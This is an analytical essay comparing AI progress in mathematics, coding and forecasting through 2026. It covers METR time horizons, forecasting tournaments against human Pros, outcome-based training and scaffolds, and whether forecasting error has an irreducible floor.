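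The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day, and it passed.

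Alpöge and Claude shared the work. In Alpöge's account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier setting and then steered towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a key suggestion near the end. Choosing where to search takes judgment, and here a person did much of the choosing. OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what a model can do with little guidance.

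### Coding and the length of tasks

The best-known early programming benchmark is SWE-bench, which gives a model a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project and checks its changes with the project's own tests. When Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *SWE-bench* (2023), the best model they tried, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the tasks. By August 2025 the best score was around 75%, according to a reader's comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because developers had by then moved to a smaller set of tasks that people had checked for fairness.

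A percentage like this stops being informative as it nears 100. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, therefore measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do a task and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results, roughly

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

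where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself usually works several times faster than that.

GPT-5's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. tdo noted that METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate, but only 25 minutes for 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.8, so GPT-5 should have completed nearly a quarter of ten-hour tasks and failed about 2% of one-minute ones. Luck from one attempt to the next does not explain all of this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about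 a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (95% interval 5 to 66) |
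| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week, on a newer set of tasks |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that METR published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months. That fits the table, which shows three doublings, from 5 hours to about 40, in about ten months.

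Growth has also sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Part of the apparent acceleration may depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with no change in the models (METR, 2026).

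Even people who follow AI closely have guessed too low. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours within weeks, and in March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By November the longest horizon was at about the top of Cotra's range.

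The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. METR mostly estimates how long a person would take on the longest tasks, and in January it had measured times for only five of the 31 longest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty about human times included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's programmers were systematically fast or slow, by about as much as one programmer typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A horizon reported as one work week could then really be about two days or more than two work weeks.

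METR also has reasons to be cautious about what a time horizon means. Its programmers start each task without knowing the project, as a new contractor would, so someone who already knew it would often finish sooner. The tasks behind the trend are self-contained, and a program can score them. On METR's newer tasks that require judgment, models still do worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

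*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam, an author and investor, used figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. By these figures, the horizon on real work at 80% reliability was about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer. METR hadn't measured those models, so Naam inferred their horizons from a general index of benchmark scores, which adds error. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the staff's requests may have been impossible, which would make the AI look worse than it is. But it would take a lot of impossible requests to produce a 33-fold gap, and real work is surely much messier than a test.

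Yet AI can also finish far larger jobs than METR's horizon suggests. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. They ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days, which would take a person years. A port suits AI unusually well, because many copies of a model can translate different parts at once and the old program shows what the new one should do. METR would not count the port as one very long task, for much the same reason that it doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task.

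The same models can port half a million lines of code in under two weeks but still fail at many short requests from the people who built them. In an August review, Cotra reported a similar contrast outside programming, with AI well ahead of her January forecasts in mathematics but nowhere near able to organize a wedding for a hundred guests.

### Why the slopes can't be compared

The measures for mathematics, coding and forecasting use different units that can't be converted into one another, so plotting all three on one chart would not show which is rising fastest.

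GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both came out in February 2025, so their gains over GPT-4 cover the same two years. The best difficulty-adjusted Brier score on ForecastBench fell from 0.131 for GPT-4 to 0.101 for GPT-4.5, a 23% reduction in error. METR's time horizon grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These two figures are not directly comparable, because a tenfold reduction in the Brier score would have taken it to 0.013, far below what the best people achieve and perhaps below what anyone could.

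The forecasting gain can also look large or small depending on how it is expressed. The drop in Brier score from 0.131 to 0.101 is a rise of 4.4 points on the 100-point Brier Index, but it equals 60% of the gap between GPT-4 and the superforecasters.

The measures also have different limits. A percentage score can't go above 100, and how fast it rises depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model can improve for years while scoring close to zero and then solve nearly all of them within a few months. Some of FrontierMath's jump from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months may reflect this. A time horizon has no upper limit, so it can keep doubling as long as people can write longer tasks. A Brier score can't fall below the irreducible error, and nobody knows how large that is. Brier scores must improve more slowly as they approach that limit, even if the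 models are improving as fast as ever.

Even on one scale, equal steps may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalyzed 228 of METR's tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people two minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI made most of that easier jump between 2023 and early 2025, so the trend line for those years probably overstates the models' progress.

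Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks to put mathematics and software on related scales, but these scales don't cover forecasting. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software. The same model doesn't always lead in both fields, so "AI was ahead in coding and mathematics" can refer to different systems.

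### When AI passed the same people

Comparing dates avoids the problem of units. In any field, we can ask when the best AI first matched ordinary people, people with serious training, and the best people available. This only requires ranking the AI and the people on the same questions.

Choosing comparable groups is harder. "Trained practitioners" below means people who practice regularly but were not selected for exceptional skill, such as regular entrants in programming contests or the Metaculus Cup. The best specialists have two rows because a test with known answers and an unsolved problem are very different standards.

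| Human group | Mathematics | Coding | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | By March 2023 (GPT-4 on the SAT) | 2021 or earlier (doubtful, since few people can program) | Between late 2024 and October 2025 (ForecastBench, with market prices shown) |
| Trained practitioners | September 2024 (o1 on contest problems) | September 2024 in contests (o1); 2025 or 2026 for ordinary software work (doubtful) | Summer 2025 (doubtful, one Metaculus Cup) |
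| Best specialists, on set questions | July 2025 (olympiad gold); July 2026 (perfect score) | September 2025 (world finals of a student contest) | Level by spring or July 2026, not ahead |
| Best specialists, on problems they had failed to solve | May 2026 (Erdős problem) to November 2026 (Riemann hypothesis) | No clear equivalent | No clear equivalent |

The coding dates come mainly from contests. OpenAI reported that o1 did better than 89% of competitors on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. But contest problems are short and precise, and a good contest programmer isn't necessarily a good engineer. No test gives a clear date for everyday software work. METR's horizon measures how long a task AI can complete, not whether AI does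 it better than the people whose times define the task's length.

The forecasting date is doubtful because it relies on a single tournament, the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, in which Mantic placed eighth. That was well above the middle of the entrants who answered most of the questions, so the best bot had probably overtaken the typical regular entrant by then or a little earlier. The date could be off by several months in either direction.

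The date for the general public applies only to models that had access to market prices. If forecasting should mean estimating a probability without those prices, the first forecasting date in the table should be later and be attributed to specialized systems.

From these dates, the lag of forecasting behind mathematics works out as follows. A minus sign means that forecasting got there first.

| Starting point in mathematics | Matching point in forecasting | Lag |
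|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 beats most SAT takers, March 2023 | AI passes the public, late 2024 to October 2025 | 19 to 31 months |
| o1 beats most contest entrants, September 2024 | Mantic's eighth place, September 2025 | about 12 months |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Level with Pros, spring 2026 | 6 to 10 months |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Probable parity on ForecastBench, July 2026 | 12 months |
| Perfect olympiad score, July 2026 | Probable parity on ForecastBench, July 2026 | none |
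| Navier–Stokes solution, September 2026 | Probable parity on ForecastBench, July 2026 | −2 months |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Probable parity on ForecastBench, July 2026 | −4 months |

Forecasting is usually said to have trailed coding and mathematics by about a year, which is right if one counts from olympiad gold. Even that could be too high, because the bots may have caught up with the Pros in late 2025, when Metaculus wasn't comparing them. If one counts from the coding contest in September 2025, forecasting reached the level of the best people eight months later, at the end of the spring tournament, or ten months later, if one uses the July announcement.

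Olympiad gold may be a stricter or a looser standard than parity with superforecasters. The first superforecasters were the top 2% of a large group of volunteers, while olympiad gold medalists are the top tenth of a group that countries have already selected from millions of students. On that view gold is the stricter standard, and since AI met it first, forecasting's true lag was longer than a year. But gold medalists are teenagers, and professional mathematicians know far more, whereas superforecasters and Pros are among the best forecasters of any age. If the proper match for them is the professional mathematician at work, First Proof is the closest test, and in June 2026 the best system there still failed on four problems out of ten. By that standard, forecasting was level with mathematics or slightly ahead.

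The lag also shrinks further down the table, from around two years to zero. AI took about three and a half years to go from beating most SAT takers to solving a problem that the world's mathematicians had failed to solve. In forecasting, it went from the level of the public to that of the best forecasters in 9 to 21 months, partly because the gap was smaller. Superforecasters lead ordinary people by only about six points on the Brier Index, while most adults couldn't understand the statement of a research problem in mathematics.

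This order of events counts against using forecasting as an early warning. In 2025, ForecastBench showed that AI was still worse than superforecasters in the same months that AI won olympiad gold and a world programming final. The July 2026 announcement came before that autumn's proofs but gave no useful warning of them, because the Erdős result had already appeared in May and the perfect olympiad scores came in the same week as the announcement.

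### After the human level

In mathematics, AI matched the best people on set questions and has since produced proofs that no person had found in decades of trying, or in 167 years in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. It has done nothing comparable in forecasting, where the best bots were level with the Pros in spring 2026 and again in summer.

Some of this contrast comes from differences in scoring. A mathematical model that solves only one open problem in ten, about the success rate of OpenAI's October release, can still make history, because a checked proof stays proved and nobody subtracts the failures. Forecasters have to answer every question, and each bad forecast counts against their average. Mathematical AI would look much less superhuman if people judged it by its average over all 4,000 problems, though people had solved none of them.

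A breakthrough in forecasting would also be hard to recognize. Suppose an AI gave a 60% chance to an upheaval that every expert put at 5%, and the upheaval happened. The AI might have seen something the experts missed, or it might have been overconfident and lucky. It would take a long run of such forecasts to tell which, whereas one proof was enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

Forecasting has also had less time. The Erdős problem came ten months after olympiad gold, and the Navier–Stokes solution came 14 months after it. In December 2025, five months after the gold medals, AI was about as good at mathematics as very gifted students, and an observer might have concluded that it was leveling off. December 2026 is five months after the parity announcement in forecasting. If forecasting followed the same schedule as mathematics, the first clearly superhuman results would arrive between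 May and September 2027.

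## Why forecasting trailed

The forecasting bots ran on the same models that were winning medals in mathematics, but by most counts they took months longer to match the best human forecasters. One possible reason is that AI companies train models heavily on tasks that a program can check immediately, while a forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known. The bots may also have lacked good search tools and developers willing to put in the time. Or the models may have reasoned badly about how people and institutions behave. Each explanation leads to a different expectation of how well AI will do at skills that nobody can score, such as strategic advice.

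### Learning from outcomes

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding came from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A model tries a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The program checks code by running tests, and checks mathematics by comparing the final answer with the known one or verifying a proof. These checks take seconds, and a bad method rarely passes them.

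A forecast may take months to settle, and even then the outcome is a poor guide to whether it was any good. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance, and a model answers the question twice, once with 70% and once with an overconfident 95%. If the reward is minus the Brier score, so that higher is better, the two answers earn:

| | Reward for 70% | Reward for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens (70 times in 100) | −0.09 | −0.0025 |
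| It doesn't happen (30 times in 100) | −0.49 | −0.9025 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.27 |

On any single question the overconfident answer will probably earn more, and the better one is ahead only on average.

A standard training method from mathematics removes even that advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

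With two attempts, the one with the higher reward gets +1 and the other gets −1, no matter how much their rewards differ. In the example, the 95% answer gets +1 on 70 questions and −1 on 30, so training makes the model more overconfident.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, ran into this problem. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When they stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the share fell to 7.9%. But the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese mid-answer, so they had to add penalties for both.

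Researchers trained a small model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and, in a larger run, on another 100,000 generated by software. They then tested it on 1,265 later questions. Its Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190, which beat OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202) but not the market price (0.151). Most of the gain came from the Polymarket questions. The best version trained on them alone reached 0.199, and adding the generated questions and averaging seven forecasts lowered the score by only another 0.009.

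Developers don't have to wait months for each of these rewards, because they can use backtesting, which means training a model on past events more recent than its existing training data. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned old news into training questions this way in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They avoided yes-or-no questions because a model has a 50% chance of getting one right even with bad reasoning. They asked open-ended questions instead, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.

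Making good forecasting questions meant discarding most of the drafts. One team's software drafted 745,000 questions from about 248,000 articles and kept 52,183. Many drafts gave away the answer, and a model trained on those got worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for hints. After training on the cleaned set, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) forecast about as well as much larger commercial models. It also became better calibrated on tests unrelated to forecasting.

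Results from 2026 are similar. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved a mid-sized model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model then beat one seven times larger. Mantic, whose bot did well in the Metaculus Cup, trained an open model from OpenAI until it roughly matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro on past Metaculus questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that does wait for events to resolve. It stores each forecast with the reasoning behind it and rewards the model once the outcome is known. The three models trained this way improved over successive days.

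The delay is manageable, but the supply of questions is limited. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues could use each question only once, because on a second pass the model just learned the outcomes. A new model also has the fewest unseen events to learn from. FutureSearch, which builds and tests AI forecasters, says the training data for Claude Opus 5 run to May 2026, and it had tested the model by August. A developer who wanted to train such a model on later events would then have had about three months of news, and no questions that take five years to resolve.

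The difficulty of learning from outcomes helps explain why mathematics and coding got ahead. It explains less about how forecasting caught up, because few of the tournament bots seem to have been trained on outcomes. Of 19 prize-winning developers who answered Metaculus's survey in mid-2025, only one used a model given extra training in forecasting. The winner in spring 2026 used ordinary commercial models. AI companies may have trained those models on forecasting questions without announcing it. If they didn't, the bots caught up mainly because of skills the models had learned from other tasks.

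### What scaffolds added

A forecaster that can't look anything up is at a disadvantage. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested eight leading models with and without search. Search improved every model, by an average of 3.4 points on the 100-point Brier Index, and brought the best ones level with the market consensus, which they had all trailed without it.

Search is one part of a scaffold. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In autumn 2025, the five best scaffolded bots beat a plain bot using the same model, GPT-5, by 5 to 11 peer score points per question. (Peer scores compare each entrant with all the others on the same question.) Plain models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so the lead equals roughly six to twelve months of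 progress, with nine in the middle. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the five bots were the best of a large field and some of their lead will have been luck.

In early 2025 the choice of model mattered more than the scaffolding built around it. When Metaculus's own plain bot won the bot tournament that winter, Wilson and Bash concluded that the model was the most important factor and that scaffolding made only a marginal difference. But the tournament was not a fair test of scaffolding. Most entrants had avoided the winning bot's model, o1, because it was expensive, so the plain bot was competing mostly against scaffolds built on weaker models.

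A fairer comparison is between twsummerbot and Metaculus's plain GPT-4o bot, since both used the same older model. Twsummerbot, which let the model choose its tools as it went, averaged 5.5 points and came eighth. The plain bot averaged −5.5 and came 44th out of 45. At 0.9 points a month, that 11-point difference equals about a year of model progress. A good scaffold could evidently help a lot even then, but most of the other prize winners either had only small leads over the plain bot with the same model or used several models and couldn't be compared.

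By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey were using a leading model, and differences between scaffolds became easier to see. Winners called a model about 28 times per question, and the others about seven times. The top 15 spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 in the bottom half. The survey also linked several specific habits with success. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, which covers spring 2026, shows that most of those links weakened or disappeared:

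| Practice | Correlation with score, autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Capping forecasts, for example at 95% | 0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating historical base rates | 0.38 (winners only) | 0.02 |
| Spending more hours on the bot | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Metaculus tested 33 features across about 40 bots in its spring survey, and none was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The strongest link was with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast (0.42). Bot makers had a clear score and hundreds of resolved questions but still couldn't reliably say which parts of their scaffolds worked.

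Lack of effort is hard to rule out as a cause of the delay. The person who built the best bot of mid-2025 spent between 41 and 80 hours on it, far less than goes into a commercial coding tool. But some bots reached the top ten in autumn after less than 40 hours' work, and people who put in more time that season did not do clearly better, which suggests that lack of effort was not the main cause.

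### Errors of research and errors of judgment

A tournament score doesn't show whether a bot missed an important fact or found it and drew the wrong conclusion. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues built a test called Bench to the Future 2 partly to separate these two errors (*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, 2026). It has 1,417 questions about events in late 2025, mostly in politics, policy, economics and the courts. For each question, the researchers saved about 10,000 web pages from before the outcome was known. An AI agent can search those pages without coming across the answer, and researchers can repeat the test as often as they like.

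All five researchers work at FutureSearch, which sells forecasts made by the system that performs best in their paper. They therefore have an interest in showing that ordinary models leave room for improvement.

They first had four models do their own research. Then they gave all four the same research summaries and didn't let them search any further. The Brier scores were as follows, with lower being better:

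| Model | Own research | Same summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus did best when it did its own research, but Gemini did best when every model had the same evidence. Opus seems to have been better at research, and Gemini better at judging the evidence it was given. Opus's score worsened by 0.022 when it couldn't search, which equals the gap between the best and worst models when all had the same evidence. Research and judgment therefore mattered about equally in this test.

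The researchers also compared two versions of Gemini, giving both the same summaries and instructions. The newer version scored better, at 0.129 compared with 0.138 for the older one. Neither version did any research of its own, so better research can't explain the improvement.

The two kinds of error overlap, because it takes judgment to know what to search for. One question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a bill on recycling and waste by the end of 2025. The bill had stalled repeatedly, and Opus gave it a 30% chance. Opus ran 17 searches on the bill's number and its progress through the legislature, but none on the climate summit that Brazil was about to host, which gave the government a strong reason to want the bill passed. The house approved it 12 days before the summit opened. When the researchers ran Opus again, it found the summit but gave it too little weight, raising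 its forecast only to 35%.

Opus also took threats too literally. Nigeria's university lecturers were on a two-week warning strike, and their union's president said the next stage would be "total and there will be no going back". Opus gave a 72% chance of another long strike. But at the same press conference the president also said the union would meet again before deciding, and the two sides had already made progress on five of the union's seven demands. Opus noted both points in its research but left the first out of its final reasoning and gave the second little weight. The union called off the strike early and signed an agreement in December.

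FutureSearch's forecaster gave 70% for the Brazilian bill and 30% for the strike. Overall it scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for Opus on the same questions. Averaging two runs of Opus with one each of Gemini and GPT-5.4 gave 0.125, so almost half of the forecaster's lead over Opus could have come from averaging. The forecaster was also much more likely to discuss in its written reasoning how its forecast might be wrong. However, the company's system imposes a structure on that reasoning, so some of the difference may be in format.

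Human forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus's worst forecasts, including those that were much less accurate than the FutureSearch system's. They found serious errors of strategic reasoning in only 24, or 18%, and judged most of the 130 to be of high quality. Training on outcomes alone would have penalized all 130, mostly teaching a model to avoid good forecasts that happened to turn out badly.

Liptay and colleagues didn't have people forecast the same questions, and people also misjudge politicians, so the test can't show that weak reasoning put AI behind. The models tested date from around the time the bots drew level with the Pros, so these mistakes are the ones that remained after most of the gap had closed. The models of early 2025 may have had different problems.

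### Accounting for the flat year and the jump

Bots made no progress against the Pros until mid-2025, then nearly caught up within a year. But they were improving even before mid-2025. Metaculus kept its plain GPT-4o bot running with few changes, and it fell from 4th of 55 in the summer of 2024 to 82nd of 96 a year later as stronger bots passed it.

The Pros may have kept their lead for reasons unrelated to the models. At the start of 2025, Metaculus added multiple-choice and numerical questions, and the bots did very badly on multiple choice, scoring −37.5 against the Pros in the first round. The Pros were also getting used to working together, and they told Metaculus that this had helped them more than AI tools had.

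Those two changes don't fully explain the lack of improvement, because the bots' scores didn't improve on yes-or-no questions alone either: they were −11.3, −8.9, −9.8 and −14.8 in the four rounds. But each of the last two rounds had only about 50 such questions, so a real gain of several points could easily have gone undetected. Many bot makers were also still avoiding the best models because of the cost, so advances in those models were slow to affect the tournament results.

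The jump between mid-2025 and early 2026, when the bots gained about 19 points on the Pros, is easier to explain. Nine months of model progress at 0.9 points a month would account for about eight of those points. Good scaffolds were worth another 5 to 11, though some bots already had them in 2025. The total of 13 to 19 points is roughly consistent with the observed gain, which has a standard error of nearly five.

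However, how much a scaffold helped depended on the model. People had been giving models search tools since at least 2024, but Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a clear improvement since autumn 2025 in how well models could use a scaffold. Extra reasoning also became more useful. In mid-2025, longer reasoning helped some bots and hurt others, including the one using o3. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning they did, and the bot that reasoned more did better in every pair. For GPT-5.1, the difference was nearly seven points.

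The best explanation is that models became good enough at reasoning and using tools for scaffolds to help. Weak reasoning, including reasoning about what to look up, held forecasting back the longest. This weakness probably lasted longer in forecasting than in mathematics because forecasting lacked the quick feedback that let developers train it away directly in mathematics. Missing tools widened the gap but were the easiest problem to fix.

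This explanation is moderately encouraging for skills with no clear score. Forecasting caught up largely without specific training, so strategic advice might also improve as general models do. If weak reasoning was the main obstacle, other kinds of judgment should improve at about the same time as forecasting. A rise in forecasting scores would then be good evidence that judgment was improving, but would give little advance warning.

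If missing tools had been the main obstacle, the right scaffold could make AI a much better adviser within months of being built, but the surveys give reason to doubt that building it would be easy. Builders of forecasting bots struggled to work out what helped even with a score to guide them, and someone building an AI strategist would have to rely on people's opinions of its advice.

The outlook is worse if the main obstacle was a lack of feedback, because strategy and philosophy provide even less feedback than forecasting. Developers would need a substitute, such as having another model grade the reasoning against a list of criteria. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) applies such rewards to forecasting. But if the people who write the criteria have poor judgment, the model will learn the same poor judgment.

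An AI company could help settle the question by training a leading model on resolved forecasting questions. As of May 2026, Metaculus knew only of smaller, open models that had matched the leading ones after such training, and it listed training a leading model this way as a future project. If the leading model's forecasts became much more accurate while its strategic advice stayed the same, a lack of feedback would seem to be the main reason forecasting had trailed. Forecasting scores would also become a worse guide to judgment, because they could rise without any improvement in judgment.

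## Whether AI can forecast far better than people

Better training, search and reasoning can lower a forecaster's error only so far, because some of what decides an election or a war hasn't happened yet when the forecast is due. The remaining, irreducible error sets a lower limit on Brier scores. If the Pros and the best bots are already near that limit, AI can't forecast far better than people, however capable it becomes.

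### Why nobody knows where the floor is

If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says f, the forecaster's expected Brier score is

expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The second term is the forecaster's own error, and it disappears when f equals p. The first term stays whatever the forecaster does.

Suppose half the questions in a test have a true probability of 50% and the rest have a true probability of 5% or 95%. A perfect forecaster would average 0.25 on the first half and 0.0475 on the second, or about 0.149 overall. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so someone who scores 0.16 has already removed about nine-tenths of the error that anyone could remove and has almost no room to improve.

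The last 0.011 is bigger than it looks, though. Because the Brier score squares errors, 0.011 is the penalty for being about 11 percentage points off on every question. An error of that size, such as pricing a 50% risk at 61%, would matter to an insurer.

Nobody can see the true probabilities for real questions. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, forecasters find out only what happened in "the single timeline we have access to". *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) points out that in mathematics, by contrast, a perfect system would always be right and completely confident, so a model that solves 90% of a set of problems has exactly 10% left to gain. Chandak and colleagues accept that social events are predictable only up to a limit, but say we don't yet know where that limit is.

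We can't infer the floor from good calibration either. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 events a 50% chance, and 500 of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the floor could be 0.25, if every event was a coin flip, or zero, if 500 were certain to happen and the other 500 were certain not to.

One way to look for the limit of predictive accuracy is to keep adding data and better statistical methods until accuracy stops improving. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) did this in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, trying to predict how often people would share each of 852 million tweets. A tweet's content explained less than 5% of the variation. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, explained almost 20%, and adding the user's past success raised this to 42%. The best model used all the information, on tweets with complete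 data, and reached 48%. Past success alone did almost as well.

Martin and colleagues concluded that much of the remaining variation was luck, but acknowledged that better data or methods might someday explain more of it. Their model used a linked article's website, category and rough topic, but it couldn't assess from the text whether people would find the article funny. Accuracy had stopped improving with the kinds of data they had in 2015, but a language model could use information they had no way to measure.

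### The 2010 study of sport and film

Reeves's doubts about large gains in forecasting go back to *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010). The paper compared prediction and betting markets with very simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

The football model used only home advantage and each team's record over its last 16 games. It predicted the final margin with a typical error of 13.7 points. The Las Vegas betting market, which had far more information, had a typical error of 13.3 points, 3% smaller. In baseball, a similar model was as accurate as the market to two decimal places, and both were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. For films, a model based on the number of screens and web searches was off by about 69% on opening-weekend revenue. A play-money market called the Hollywood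 Stock Exchange was off by about 65%, a 6% smaller error.

Goel and colleagues also checked whether the football market was missing something obvious. They gave a model the market's predicted margin and the names of the teams playing, and it did no better than the market alone. They concluded that nearly all the predictive power came from two or three facts and that prediction might have severe limits.

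On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives some numbers to support his objection that leagues keep games unpredictable on purpose. The markets' Brier score on the football games was about 0.04 better than the score for always saying 50%. The Pros' score on Metaculus is about 0.13 better than that baseline, roughly three times the difference. Pros have therefore already removed far more uncertainty than the football results suggest is possible.

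The comparison is good evidence that world events are more predictable than football, but it doesn't show much about how far forecasts could still improve. The Pros' lead of 0.13 over constant 50% answers gives them a score of about 0.12, and anywhere from very little to all of that could be irreducible error. Some of their lead also comes from questions that almost anyone would get right.

Goel and colleagues anticipated the complaint about evenly matched teams and repeated the football analysis on games between a winning team and a losing one. The markets were still only slightly ahead, with typical errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points against 13.5 for the model. Alexander isn't convinced, and he argues that the small margin on films is also misleading because the film model could already distinguish a Disney blockbuster from an independent film showing on three screens, which left the market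 little to add.

Alexander also had an AI coding tool repeat the study with recent sports bets on Polymarket and Kalshi. The tool reported almost the same result as in 2010, despite far more money in the markets, but he couldn't follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for it. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a similar pattern outside sport and film, in a study of life outcomes in families that researchers had followed for 15 years. Complex models barely beat minimal ones.

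All these studies found that sophisticated methods gained little over simple ones. We would see this if forecasting error were near its floor, but also if both kinds of method were missing the same things.

### Alexander's three estimates of the ceiling

Alexander tried to estimate how much better than people AI could become at forecasting. He used a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, Pros about 35 and perfect foresight about 100. For each estimate, he assumed that AI's eventual lead over people would be about as large as some existing lead.

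| Assumed size of AI's eventual lead | Ceiling on the scale | Average forecast for an event that happens, when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple models in 2010 | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs over the best human players | 85 | 62% |

The chess estimate takes the most steps. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have been enough to give people the advantage again. Programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three. He estimates that three pawns are worth about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, then treats that gap as equal to Samotsvety's lead over Pros.

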